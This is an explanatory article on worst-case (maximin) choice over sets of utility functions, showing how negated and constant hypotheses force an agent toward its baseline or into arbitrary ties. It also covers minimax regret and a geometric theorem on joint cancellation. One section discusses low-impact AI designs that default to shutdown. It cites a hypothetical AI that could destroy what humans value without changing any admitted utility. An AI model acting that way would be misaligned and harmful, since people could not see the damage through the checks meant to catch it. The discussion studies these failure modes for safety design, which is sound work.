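# Negated and constant value hypotheses in worst-case choice, and how they are excluded

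## What is worst-case choice over value hypotheses, and which hypotheses cause trouble?

Worst-case choice over value hypotheses is a decision rule for an agent that is unsure what to value. A *value hypothesis* is a utility function, or reward function in machine learning, that might be the correct one. The agent scores each available option under each of several value hypotheses and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest.

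Decision theory usually deals with agents who know what they want but not what will happen. With value hypotheses, the agent is uncertain about what it wants, even though the probabilities may be clear. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, gives the example of an analyst who can forecast an environmental policy's results well but is unsure of their economic value. A person choosing now what to consume later may face the same uncertainty because her tastes could change. So may a planner acting on someone else's behalf. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, point out that determining a person's utility function may be impossible or too expensive, so the planner may have to work with a set of possible functions.

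The choice then depends on which value hypotheses are in the set. Two kinds cause trouble because they are so easy to include: the negation of another hypothesis, and a hypothesis that gives every outcome the same value.

### What a utility function leaves open

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. To guide choices between risky options, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must also be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure these gaps with lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4, the expected utility of the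 lottery.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying each number by 4 and adding 1 puts Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5, and these numbers represent the same preferences. In general, u and a·u + b represent the same preferences for any constant b and any positive constant a.

So a utility of zero does not mark a neutral outcome without an added assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses that the levels and units of two people's utility functions cannot be compared without further assumptions, even if the two people rank every option and every lottery identically. The condition that a be positive rules out multiplying by −1, which would turn the best outcome into the worst rather than just change the unit.

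### The maximin rule

Call the set of value hypotheses over which the agent takes the worst case the *admitted set*, V. A policy π is anything the agent could do, including a plan that involves chance, and E[v | π] is the expected value of π according to hypothesis v. The *maximin* rule is then:

choose π to maximize the minimum, over all v in V, of E[v | π].

In a simple example of the rule, an agent has three options, A, B and C, with values 10, 0 and −5 under one hypothesis, u. Option B is the *baseline*, the default policy, such as shutting down. The agent may also choose a lottery between the options.

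Now let a second hypothesis w give A, B and C the values 1, 0 and 4. Under maximin, A scores 1 (the lower of 10 and 1), B scores 0 and C scores −5. But a fair coin flip between A and C has an expected value of 2.5 under both u and w, so its score is 2.5. This is higher than the score of any pure option, and no other lottery scores higher.

An agent with a single utility function never gains by flipping a coin between options, since a mixture of options is optimal only if every option in it is already optimal. The post *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, states this as its first proposition, then shows how randomizing can help under worst-case choice over a set of utility functions. Cerreia-Vioglio explains the intuition with two options, x and y, where x is valuable exactly when y is not. A pessimist who picks either one expects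 it to be the wrong one, while a coin flip leaves a chance of getting the right one.

The calculation assumed that 1 on w's scale and 10 on u's scale are comparable. As the holiday example showed, utility functions don't establish this on their own. Replacing w with w + 100 preserves the preferences but changes the values to 101, 100 and 104. Now u is lower everywhere, so w no longer affects the result and the rule picks A. Anyone using maximin must therefore choose a zero point and a unit for every hypothesis, which is called *normalization*. Cerreia-Vioglio picks an arbitrary outcome and requires every candidate to give it the value 1. Another convention sets the baseline to 0 under every hypothesis, as with u and w above. Both conventions fix the level but not the unit.

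An admitted set can be infinite. *infrafunctions and robust optimization* considers an agent that sees a utility function U and believes it is a corrupted copy of the true one. The agent admits every function whose average distance from U, under some reference distribution over options, is at most a small number ε. There are infinitely many such functions, and they can differ greatly from U on options that have little probability under the reference distribution.

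### Sets of hypotheses and sets of probabilities

An agent may also have some idea of how probable each hypothesis is without being able to settle on exact numbers. A *credal set* represents this uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, none of which the agent singles out as correct. The best-known use of such sets in economics is Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, in which a decision maker has one utility function and a set of probability distributions over states of the world, and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. When the uncertainty is about values, the distributions range over value hypotheses instead.

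If the credal set contains every distribution over V, it leads to the same maximin choice as V itself. A policy's expected value under a distribution over hypotheses is a weighted average of the values E[v | π], so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. It can equal the lowest, because the credal set includes the distributions that put all their weight on a single hypothesis. With option A, for instance, a probability q on u and 1 − q on w gives an expected value of 1 + 9q, which is lowest at q = 0, where it is 1, the score A had before.

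A smaller credal set is less pessimistic. If the agent requires u and w each to have a probability of at least 0.1, the worst case for A rises from 1 to 1.9. The agent could get the same result by admitting the hypotheses 0.9u + 0.1w and 0.1u + 0.9w in place of u and w. Restricting the probabilities is therefore equivalent to admitting a different set of hypotheses, made up of weighted averages of the original ones.

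### Maccheroni's result

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives conditions under which a person's ranking of lotteries amounts to worst-case choice over a set of utility functions, meaning that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its lowest expected utility over the set is higher. The ranking must be complete, consistent, continuous and convex, where convex means that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either. Also, if she prefers F to G, she must still prefer F when both are mixed with the best available outcome in the same proportion. Maccheroni interprets this as the behavior of a conservative person who has no clear evaluation of the outcomes, considers many evaluations and goes by the worst.

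The theorem needs a small correction. *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes that meets all the conditions, but where no set of utility functions has a member that attains the minimum at certain lotteries on the edge of the range. The representation holds if "minimum" is replaced with "infimum", the greatest lower bound, which a set can approach without reaching. For a finite list of hypotheses, the two are the same.

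Cerreia-Vioglio describes the model as the dual of Gilboa and Schmeidler's, with uncertainty about values instead of probabilities. He also interprets it as a cautious way to complete a partial ranking. The agent first ranks one lottery above another only when all its hypotheses agree, then uses the worst case to compare the many pairs this leaves unranked.

The theorem starts from preferences that somebody already has and derives a set of utilities from them. A designer who wants an agent to use maximin must instead specify the set first, and the theorem is no guide to which utilities to admit.

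### Negated, constant and degenerate hypotheses

A *negated hypothesis* is −u when u is also a candidate. It reverses u's ranking of all outcomes. In the example, it gives A, B and C the values −10, 0 and 5. Working out what maximin chooses when both u and −u are in the set needs its own section.

A *constant hypothesis* gives every outcome the same value, so every policy is optimal under it. Constant functions also arise in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem on decisions under ambiguity. If a person is indifferent between all acts, a constant utility fits her preferences when combined with any set of probabilities, so her choices reveal nothing about her beliefs. Gilboa and Schmeidler exclude this case with a non-degeneracy axiom, which requires a person to prefer at least one act to another. Her preferences determine the set of probabilities uniquely only if this axiom holds.

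The broader term *degenerate hypothesis* covers any hypothesis that fits the evidence but gives no usable guidance. Constant functions are the simplest example. Another is a hypothesis that rewards only the exact action the agent observed a person take. If the person picked A, this hypothesis gives A the value 10 and every other option 0. It fits the observation as well as any hypothesis could, but it doesn't help when a new option D appears.

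These functions enter a set through a general recipe for building it, not because anyone adds them on purpose. The simplest recipe is to include every function. A designer who wants to presuppose nothing might admit every function with values between −1 and 1. That range is symmetric, so the set contains −v whenever it contains v, and it also contains many constant functions. Suppose each of A, B and C may have the value −1, 0 or 1. That makes 27 functions, of which three are constant and the other 24 form 12 pairs of opposites. Fixing the baseline B at 0 leaves nine functions, of which one is constant and the other eight form four pairs of opposites. The same holds without any limits on the range. Danan and colleagues note that the utility functions suitable for ranking lotteries form a linear space that contains all the constants, and a linear space contains the negative of each of its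 members.

### Learning values from behavior

Evidence about what a person wants should shrink the set of hypotheses. The basic measure of how well a hypothesis fits the evidence is its *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis were true. The probability that the hypothesis is true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Hypotheses are usually compared by the ratio of their likelihoods. If a person's action had a probability of 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another, it favors the first by two to one. Ratios from independent observations multiply, so three such observations favor the first by eight to one.

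*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's policy, or from samples of the person following it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high reward. Many reward functions nearly always explain the same behavior. The *feasible reward set* contains all the reward functions under which the behavior fits the assumed model of the person, and a cautious designer may want to include all of them as hypotheses. Take the nine functions above with B at 0, and suppose a person who always picks a best option picks A. Five of the nine remain, including the constant 0, since picking A is optimal if everything is equally good. The five contain no pair of opposites, but only because we assume that she picks a best option.

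Real people do not always pick the best option, and the usual way to allow for that is *Boltzmann-rational choice*. In this model a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value):

P(x | v, β) = exp(β·v(x)) / Σ_y exp(β·v(y)),

where the sum runs over all the options y she could have chosen. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. Adding a constant to v changes nothing, because it cancels between top and bottom. Doubling v has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little until somebody has fixed the unit of v. With β = 0.1, the hypotheses from the example predict the following when a person faces all three options:

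| Hypothesis | Value of A, B, C | Probability of choosing A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10, 0, −5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Constant | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −u | −10, 0, 5 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Reward for copying | 10, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The column for A shows the likelihood of each hypothesis after one observed choice of A. The likelihood of u is about five times that of −u and a little under twice that of the constant hypothesis.

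These numbers assume that β is positive. A designer who doubts the person's rationality may want to allow negative β, which describes someone who systematically picks what is worse for her. In the formula, β and v appear only as a product, and (−β) × (−v) equals β × v. Someone who values u and tends to choose well therefore behaves exactly like someone who values −u and tends to choose badly. If the designer admits both descriptions, the negated hypothesis is back in the set with the same likelihood as the original.

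## What does the rule choose when a utility and its negation are both admitted?

If the admitted set contains only u and −u, maximin picks a policy whose expected utility is zero. A policy π with expected utility m = E[u | π] under u has expected utility −m under −u, so its worst-case expected utility is −|m|. This is never positive, and it is zero only when m is zero.

In the previous section's example, A, B and C have values 10, 0 and −5 under u. With −u also in the set, their worst-case scores are −10, 0 and −5, so the agent chooses B, the baseline. It also ranks C above A, even though C is the worst option under u, because −5 is closer to zero than 10.

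B is not the only optimal choice. A lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of C has expected utility 10/3 − 10/3 = 0, so it ties with B, as does every mixture of B with this lottery. Both u and −u make B and the lottery equally good, so nobody who holds either function would object to the tie. But maximin gives the agent no reason to choose between B, which is certain to leave things as they are, and the lottery, which is certain to change them.

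### How the zero point decides the choice

For any constant k, the function k − u represents the same preferences as −u, but it changes what maximin chooses. The agent now maximizes the lower of m and k − m, which is highest at m = k/2, or as close to k/2 as the options allow. By choosing k, the designer can make the agent pick any of the three options:

| Second hypothesis | Its values for A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
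|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −u | −10, 0, 5 | −10 | 0 | −5 | B (tied with lotteries) |
| 20 − u | 10, 20, 25 | 10 | 0 | −5 | A |
| −10 − u | −20, −10, −5 | −20 | −10 | −5 | C |

In all three rows, the second hypothesis ranks C first and A last, with the same relative gaps between the options. The preferences are the same in every row, but the agent's choice changes from the best option under u to the worst.

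The two hypotheses give a policy the same value exactly when m = k/2. Therefore, if a convention makes all hypotheses agree on the value of some reference outcome, that outcome is an optimal choice for an opposed pair. If the convention sets the baseline's value to 0, the agent picks the baseline. Cerreia-Vioglio's convention gives an arbitrary outcome the value 1 under every hypothesis, and if that outcome is A, the agent picks A. Such a convention is harmless in a theorem that represents existing preferences, but a designer who adopts it unintentionally chooses the agent's action.

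Dropping the reference outcome and instead rescaling every hypothesis to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best doesn't help. Then u gives A, B and C the values 1, 1/3 and 0, and −u gives them 0, 2/3 and 1. B has a worst-case value of 1/3, but a fair coin flip between A and C has a worst-case value of 1/2, which is the highest possible. So the agent would rather gamble between the two extremes than stay at the baseline, even though this convention seems neutral.

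The unit matters less. If both hypotheses give the baseline 0, multiplying −u by 3 doesn't change the choice, because the lower of m and −3m is still highest at m = 0. Otherwise the unit matters. For example, the agent aims for m = 10 with 20 − u and for m = 5 with 20 − 3u.

### Why the baseline is optimal in general

The natural convention for a cautious agent is to set the baseline to 0 under every hypothesis. If every hypothesis in V gives the baseline an expected value of 0, and V contains both a function v and −v, then no policy has a positive worst case, so the baseline is optimal.

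For any policy π, the minimum over V is at most the lower of E[v | π] and −E[v | π], which is −|E[v | π]|. So no policy scores above 0, and the baseline scores exactly 0.

The proof doesn't use the other hypotheses in V. Even if a thousand of them favored A by a wide margin, one opposed pair would still keep the best achievable score at 0. The pair doesn't need to concern anything important. A hypothesis about the color of the office walls and its negation are enough, provided that every useful policy slightly changes the expected value of the walls.

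### Ties with the baseline, and how to break them

Another policy ties with the baseline exactly when no hypothesis in V gives it a negative expected value. For a utility and its negation, both expected values must then be 0. An agent that leaves the baseline must therefore keep the average of every disputed quantity unchanged and do no expected harm under the remaining hypotheses.

Each opposed pair adds one equation that the policy must satisfy. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle, and the pair u and −u restricts the policy to a line segment from B to the lottery over A and C. A second pair that isn't a rescaling of the first leaves only B. With n outcomes, n − 1 independent pairs are enough to leave only the baseline. In the earlier example of nine functions, which give B the value 0 and A and C the values −1, 0 or 1, a policy's worst-case score is minus the probability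 that it chooses anything other than B. The baseline B is therefore the unique best choice for an agent that admits every function.

If some hypotheses are admitted without their negations, there may be a reason to prefer one of two tied policies. Suppose the hypotheses are u, −u and w, where w gives A, B and C the values 1, 0 and 4. The lottery over A and C has an expected value of 1/3 + 8/3 = 3 under w, and 0 under u and −u. B has a value of 0 under all three. The lottery is therefore better than B under w and no worse under u and −u, but maximin treats them as equal because the lowest value of each is 0.

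A lexicographic tie-break fixes this. If two policies have the same lowest value, the agent compares their second-lowest values, then their third-lowest, and so on. The lottery's values in ascending order are 0, 0 and 3, and B's are 0, 0 and 0, so the agent prefers the lottery. But the tie-break only works if the tied policies differ in value under some hypothesis. With u and −u alone, every tied policy has the value 0 under both.

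Another remedy is to add a small multiple of a utility g that the agent is supposed to pursue. The agent then maximizes

ε·E[g | π] + the minimum, over all v in V, of E[v | π],

for some small positive ε. If V contains u and −u, and g is w, the lottery scores 3ε and B scores 0, so the agent picks the lottery. There is also a limit on the damage. If g gives the baseline 0 as well, the baseline's total is 0 and the chosen policy's total is at least that, so no hypothesis in V loses more than ε times the gain in g.

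But a small extra term has no effect on the choice if V contains the negation of g. When V contains u and −u, and g is u, the agent maximizes εm − |m|, which is highest at m = 0 for every ε below 1. If ε is above 1, the agent picks A, and the worst case no longer restrains it.

Stuart Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) uses a small term of this kind in a sketch of a *satisficer*, an agent that settles for a good enough result. The satisficer is designed by an agent that wants u to be high and v to be low but doesn't yet know what either function is. A second agent, which maximizes εu + v, can veto the design. The designer has no reason to build a satisficer that raises v much, and the second agent would veto one that lowers v much. Because v could be almost anything, Armstrong hoped that this would keep the satisficer's impact low in general.

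### Shutting down as a guarantee

Some designers regard an agent that falls back on the baseline as working as intended. One proposal for a low-impact AI applies maximin to a set of utility functions, after shifting each so that immediate shutdown has an expected value of 0. The AI then acts only if its action lowers none of these utilities compared with shutting down. According to the proposal, if both v and −v are in the set, the AI might be unable to do anything except shut down, but this is acceptable because the AI at least does not reduce any of the utilities in expectation.

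This guarantee is real but narrow. It concerns expected values given the AI's information, so it depends on the quality of that information and of the AI's forecasts. If the designers know something the AI doesn't, the AI may take an action they can already see is harmful. The guarantee also allows the AI to choose any policy that ties with shutdown, including a gamble like the lottery over A and C.

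The protection also covers only the functions in the set. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar problem in a comment on Armstrong's design: if no v under consideration is close to human values, an agent could destroy what humans value without changing the expected value of any v. Admitting more functions reduces this risk but makes opposed pairs more likely. If the designer admits every function, the protection is complete, but the AI only shuts down.

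One objection to the low-impact proposal is that if a constant added to one utility function puts it well below the others, that function will always be the lowest, and the AI will spend its attention and resources on it alone. The reply was that shifting the functions to equal 0 at the status quo mostly prevents this, although one function may still be much harder to raise above 0 than the others and so draw more of the resources.

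The shift to 0 doesn't fix the scale of either function, so maximin's choice still depends on how they are scaled. Suppose the AI can divide 11 units of a resource between two goals. Each unit spent on the first goal raises the first function by 1, and each unit spent on the second raises the second function by 0.1. Maximin spends 1 unit on the first goal and 10 on the second, which brings both functions to 1. Multiplying the second function by 10 would leave the preferences it represents unchanged, but maximin would then split the resource evenly.

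### The least favorable mixture

There is another way to see why an opposed pair is so damaging. Maximin looks like a rule for an agent without probabilities, but the *minimax theorem* shows that the agent behaves as if it had a particular set of probabilities over its hypotheses. For a finite set of hypotheses, and with lotteries allowed, the theorem states that

max over π of min over v of E[v | π] = min over q of max over π of Σ_v q(v)·E[v | π],

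where q ranges over the ways of assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to worst-case planning over many steps, proves the same equality for uncertain rewards. His version requires the set of rewards to be closed and bounded and to contain every weighted average of its members. A finite set can meet this condition by taking in all its averages, which don't change any policy's worst case.

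The q that attains the minimum on the right is the *least favorable mixture*, the probabilities under which an agent who maximizes ordinary expected utility would do worst. The maximin policy is always a best response to this mixture. Its expected value under the mixture is at least its worst-case value, because an average can't be lower than the minimum, and by the theorem no policy has an expected value under the mixture higher than that worst-case value.

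With u and w, the least favorable mixture gives u probability 1/6 and w probability 5/6. Under this mixture, the average utilities of A, B and C are 2.5, 0 and 2.5. This is still useful guidance because it rules out B. A and C are tied, and the maximin policy flips a coin between them.

If u has probability q and −u has probability 1 − q, the averaged function is (2q − 1)·u. The agent can get a positive value by picking A when q is above 1/2, and by picking C when q is below 1/2. The least favorable mixture is therefore half and half. Its averaged function is 0 everywhere, so it is a constant hypothesis even though neither u nor −u is constant. Every policy is a best response to this mixture, so requiring a best response no longer narrows down the choice.

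Grand-Clément gives a simpler example. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One reward function gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its worst-case expected reward per step is the lower of x and 1 − x, which is highest at x = 1/2. The second reward function is 1 minus the first, so this is an opposed pair with k = 1, and an equal mixture of the two gives 1/2 per step whatever the agent does.

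Maximin still differs from maximizing expected utility under the 50-50 mixture of v and −v. Taylor's comments on Armstrong's post illustrate the difference using vetoes. Suppose an action would raise v by one and change nothing else. An agent that gives v and −v a 50% chance each is indifferent to the action. If two agents each have a veto, one acting for v and the other for −v, the second will block it, because the action must now meet two conditions instead of one. In the example with A and B, the mixed agent is indifferent between them, while maximin gives A a score of −10.

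Earlier in the same exchange, Armstrong pointed out that the mixed agent is not indifferent to everything. If it expects to find out which of v and −v is correct, it will want resources in the meantime. In his example, someone who will discover tomorrow whether she hates or loves puppies still wants a lot of money today.

We can calculate the value of such a discovery in Grand-Clément's example. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, so that earning 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. An agent that never sees its rewards can guarantee 5. An agent that sees them can choose its first action by a coin flip, then repeat that action if it earned 1 and switch if it earned 0. This guarantees 0.5 for the first step and 9 for the rest, or 9.5 in total.

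If the average of the two reward functions is added to the set, no policy can guarantee more than 5, because every policy earns exactly 5 under this constant hypothesis. Although this makes no difference to an agent that can't learn, the average is the most damaging of the three hypotheses for an agent that can. No observation helps if the average is true, so observing rewards no longer improves the worst case.

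### Hypotheses that cancel jointly

Deleting exact negations from the set doesn't solve the problem, partly because a near-negation is almost as bad. If −u is replaced by a hypothesis that gives A, B and C the values −10, 0 and 4.9, the new hypothesis is not a negation of u, even after rescaling, but B is still optimal and now nothing ties with it. If 4.9 is changed to 5.1, the agent switches from B to a lottery with roughly a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of C, for a guaranteed gain of about 0.03. A designer who knows the values only to within a few percent can't tell which of these very different policies the agent will choose.

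Another reason is that several hypotheses can cancel jointly even if no two of them are close to being opposites. Suppose a city can raise or lower its spending on parks and on roads from the current level. Three hypotheses disagree about the value of an extra unit of spending:

| Hypothesis | Value of an extra unit for parks | Value of an extra unit for roads |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 2 |
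| Third | −1 | −1 |

For any two of these hypotheses, some change is an improvement under both. Raising both budgets by one unit is worth 1 under the first and second hypotheses, cutting roads by one unit is worth 1 under the first and third, and cutting parks by one unit is worth 1 under the second and third. But the values in each column of the table add up to zero, so the gains and losses from any change also add up to zero across the three hypotheses. Any change that produces a gain under one hypothesis therefore produces a loss under another. This makes the baseline optimal, and checking the hypotheses in pairs would not reveal the problem.

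The cause is again a constant mixture. With a probability of 1/3 on each hypothesis, the average value of every change is zero. If an agent can make changes in any direction and the set of hypotheses is finite, the agent gets stuck exactly when some mixture of the hypotheses is constant. Otherwise, some change is an improvement under all of them. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) uses one half of this fact in a proof about stored patterns: if a weighted average of some vectors is zero, no direction can have a negative product with all of them. An exact negation is the smallest case, with two hypotheses. If the agent can change d independent quantities, a constant mixture never needs more than d + 1 hypotheses, so checking only pairs for cancellation is sure to catch every case only when d is 1.

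### How likely joint cancellation is

A theorem from geometry gives the probability of joint cancellation for hypotheses drawn at random. Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, asked how likely it is that N random points on a sphere all lie in the same half of it. If each point is a hypothesis, described by the value it gives to a small increase in each of d quantities, then lying in the same half means that some change is an improvement under every hypothesis. The probability is

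2^(1−N) · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(N−1, k),

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1.

Wendel's formula comes from counting patterns of gains and losses. With two quantities, each hypothesis divides the possible changes along a line through the baseline, with gains on one side and losses on the other. N such lines cut the plane into 2N sectors, and all changes within a sector have the same pattern, so only 2N of the 2^N possible patterns occur. If each hypothesis is as likely to be drawn as its negation, the pattern "a gain under every hypothesis" is as likely to occur as any other, so its probability is 2N/2^N. For three hypotheses this is 6/8. The city falls in the remaining quarter of cases, because its two missing patterns are a gain under all three hypotheses and a loss under all three. With d quantities there are 2·Σ C(N−1, k) regions, and dividing this by 2^N gives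 the formula.

With ten quantities, the results are:

| Number of hypotheses | Chance that some change improves on the baseline under all of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) rewrites the formula as the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which explains the sudden drop. That probability is exactly 1/2 when N is 2d, and it falls quickly once N is larger because the share of heads in a long series of tosses stays close to one half. The drop is sharper when there are more quantities. With 1,000 quantities, the chance of a common improvement is 50% for 2,000 hypotheses and around 1 in 100,000 for 2,200.

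*Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026) states the theorem's two assumptions in a general form. Reversing the sign of any of the hypotheses must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and any d of them must be linearly independent with probability 1. The hypotheses don't have to be drawn independently. *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) notes that Wendel's original paper already allowed for this.

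Wendel's numbers assume linear independence, which rules out a set containing both v and −v once there are two or more quantities. The numbers therefore apply to a set from which the designer has already removed every exact negation, and with 40 hypotheses, removing the negations makes almost no difference. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that for a class of vectors with independent, symmetrically distributed entries, including some that take only a few distinct values, linear dependencies change Wendel's formula by an exponentially small amount.

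Applying the theorem to an agent's choices requires two more conditions. The agent must be able to both raise and lower every quantity from the baseline, and the changes must be small enough, or the utilities simple enough, for gains and losses to add up linearly. If the baseline is at the edge of what is possible, as B is in the three-option example, the agent has fewer changes available and a common improvement is harder to find.

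The symmetry assumption matters most, because it describes a designer who has no idea whether more of anything is good or bad, and few designers are that ignorant. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a result by Wagner and Welzl that, among continuous distributions, Wendel's symmetric case makes cancellation as likely as it can be. Any tilt toward agreement therefore makes cancellation less likely or leaves it equally likely.

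But it may stop helping as the number of hypotheses grows. Let α be the lowest probability, over all possible changes, that a randomly drawn hypothesis does not count the change as an improvement. In Wendel's case α is 1/2. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that for any distribution, with at least 3d/α hypotheses, the chance of cancellation is above 1 − 2^(−d). Suppose there are ten quantities and the designer has found a change that 90% of hypotheses favor. Then α is at most 0.1, and if it is exactly 0.1, 300 hypotheses are enough to make cancellation more than 99.9% likely.

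A common improvement is more likely when the set is small. The chance of one is at least (1 − α)^N, which is the chance that all N hypotheses favor the most popular change. With α at 0.01 and 100 hypotheses, this is about 37%. Adding more hypotheses still brings the chance of a common improvement down toward zero for any α above 0. The set can grow without limit and still give the agent a reason to leave the baseline only if α is 0, meaning that no hypothesis the designer might draw prevents a common improvement.

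## What does a hypothesis that values everything equally do, and do other decision rules cope better?

A constant hypothesis does less damage than an opposed pair. It never makes a good policy look bad, but it can hide the difference between a good policy and a mediocre one. Suppose the admitted set contains u and a hypothesis that gives every outcome the value c. Every policy then has the value c under the second hypothesis, so maximin maximizes

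min(E[u | π], c).

No policy can score more than c, and every policy with E[u | π] of at least c scores exactly that. All of these policies tie. With the values 10, 0 and −5 for A, B and C, the result depends on c as follows:

| Value of c | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | All options tie |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | A and B tie |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | A (tied with lotteries such as a coin flip between A and B) |
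| 10 | 10 | 0 | −5 | A |

The constant c therefore works as a satisficing threshold. The agent cares about increases in u up to c and is indifferent to increases above it.

With more hypotheses in the set, the threshold applies to the worst case over all of them. The best guarantee under u and w was 2.5, from a coin flip between A and C. Adding a constant of 3 therefore changes nothing, but adding a constant of 1 makes option A as good as the coin flip. If the set contains several constants, only the lowest matters. A designer who admits every function with values between −1 and 1 also admits the function that is −1 everywhere. Every policy then has a worst-case score of −1, the lowest possible, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

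Deleting the constants doesn't help much. In the earlier example, 27 functions each assign −1, 0 or 1 to A, B and C. Deleting the three constants leaves functions such as those that assign −1 to two options and 0 to the third. Maximin then picks each option with probability 1/3.

### What determines the threshold

A person who is indifferent between all outcomes has the same preferences whether we write her utility as 0, −5 or a million, so her preferences can't determine the constant c. The usual ways of putting utility functions on a common scale can't either, because they divide zero by zero when the function is constant. Range normalization subtracts the function's lowest value and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest, while variance normalization subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

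Treating the constant function as a limit of nearly constant ones doesn't determine its normalized values, because the result depends on which functions are used. Range normalization turns the values 0, 0 and 0.001 for A, B and C into 0, 0 and 1, which strongly favors C. It turns 0.001, 0 and 0 into 1, 0 and 0, which strongly favors A.

A designer could skip the division and only subtract. This always gives the constant the value 0, but the effect depends on which value of u also becomes 0:

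- If it is the worst value, u becomes 15, 5 and 0, and all options tie.
- If it is the baseline's value, u stays as it was, and A and B tie.
- If it is the best value, u becomes 0, −10 and −15, and the constant has no effect.

These are the cases c = −5, c = 0 and c = 10 in the table. Under the cautious convention that the baseline is worth 0, a constant hypothesis makes the agent treat every policy that does no expected harm as equally good.

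Ties from a constant hypothesis are easier to break than those from an opposed pair. With the lexicographic tie-break, the agent picks A for every value of c, because the constant adds the same entry to both policies' lists of values and so never changes the comparison. Adding a small multiple of a utility g also breaks the tie, but the choice then depends mostly on g. The agent picks A if g is u and B if g is −u.

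### Minimax regret

Maximin with every hypothesis's best achievable value set to 0 is the same rule as minimax regret. The regret of a policy under v is its shortfall from the best policy for v:

regret(π, v) = max over π′ of E[v | π′] − E[v | π].

Under minimax regret, the agent picks the policy whose largest regret over the admitted set is smallest. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this definition for planning over many steps, with a finite list of possible environments that may have different reward functions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

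Every policy is optimal under a constant hypothesis, so every policy has zero regret and the hypothesis never affects the choice. Regret also doesn't depend on the zero point of any hypothesis, because adding a number to v changes the best achievable value and the policy's value by the same amount.

Minimax regret still has trouble with an opposed pair, u and −u. A policy with expected utility m under u has regret 10 − m under u. Under −u the best option is C, with value 5, so the policy's regret is 5 + m. The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, at m = 2.5. Replacing −u with 20 − u or −10 − u doesn't change this result, whereas maximin chose a different option for each of the three.

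The agent is still indifferent between all policies with m = 2.5, such as a coin flip between A and C, or a lottery with a 1/4 chance of A and a 3/4 chance of B. All of them are worse than the baseline if −u is correct, so the agent loses the guarantee of doing no expected harm compared with shutting down. If lotteries aren't allowed, the agent picks B, whose largest regret is 10, compared with 15 for A and C.

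Minimax regret weighs the possible gain against the possible loss. Suppose a treatment changes a patient's welfare by somewhere between −2 and 6, compared with no treatment. Maximin never treats, because the worst case is a loss. If a doctor treats with probability p, her regret is 6(1 − p) if the effect is 6 and 2p if it is −2. These are equal at p = 3/4, so minimax regret treats three patients in four. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives this kind of randomization for data in which unmeasured differences between patients leave it unclear whether treatment helps or harms. If randomization isn't possible, minimax regret treats whenever the two ends of the range add up to a positive number, as they do here.

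But because regret is sensitive to stakes, it also depends on the unit in which each hypothesis measures value. If the second hypothesis is −2u instead of −u, its regret doubles to 10 + 2m and the agent aims for m = 0. With −3u, the agent aims for m = −1.25, which is below the baseline. Maximin with the baseline at 0 aims for m = 0 in all these cases. So for an opposed pair, switching from maximin to regret replaces dependence on the zero point with dependence on the unit.

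Regret also depends on the options available. Suppose the agent can't use lotteries, and someone adds an option D with value −20 under u. The best value under −u is now 20, and the largest regrets of A, B, C and D are 30, 20, 15 and 30. The agent switches from B to C, although it doesn't choose D. Maximin would still pick B. Nehring (2009) defends such reversals in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, arguing that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

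Even so, regret's dependence on the available policies is a practical problem for anyone who wants to learn values once and reuse them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates each stakeholder's utility function instead of choosing one policy by minimax regret, because the available policies may change and a regret bound for one set of policies does not generally hold for another.

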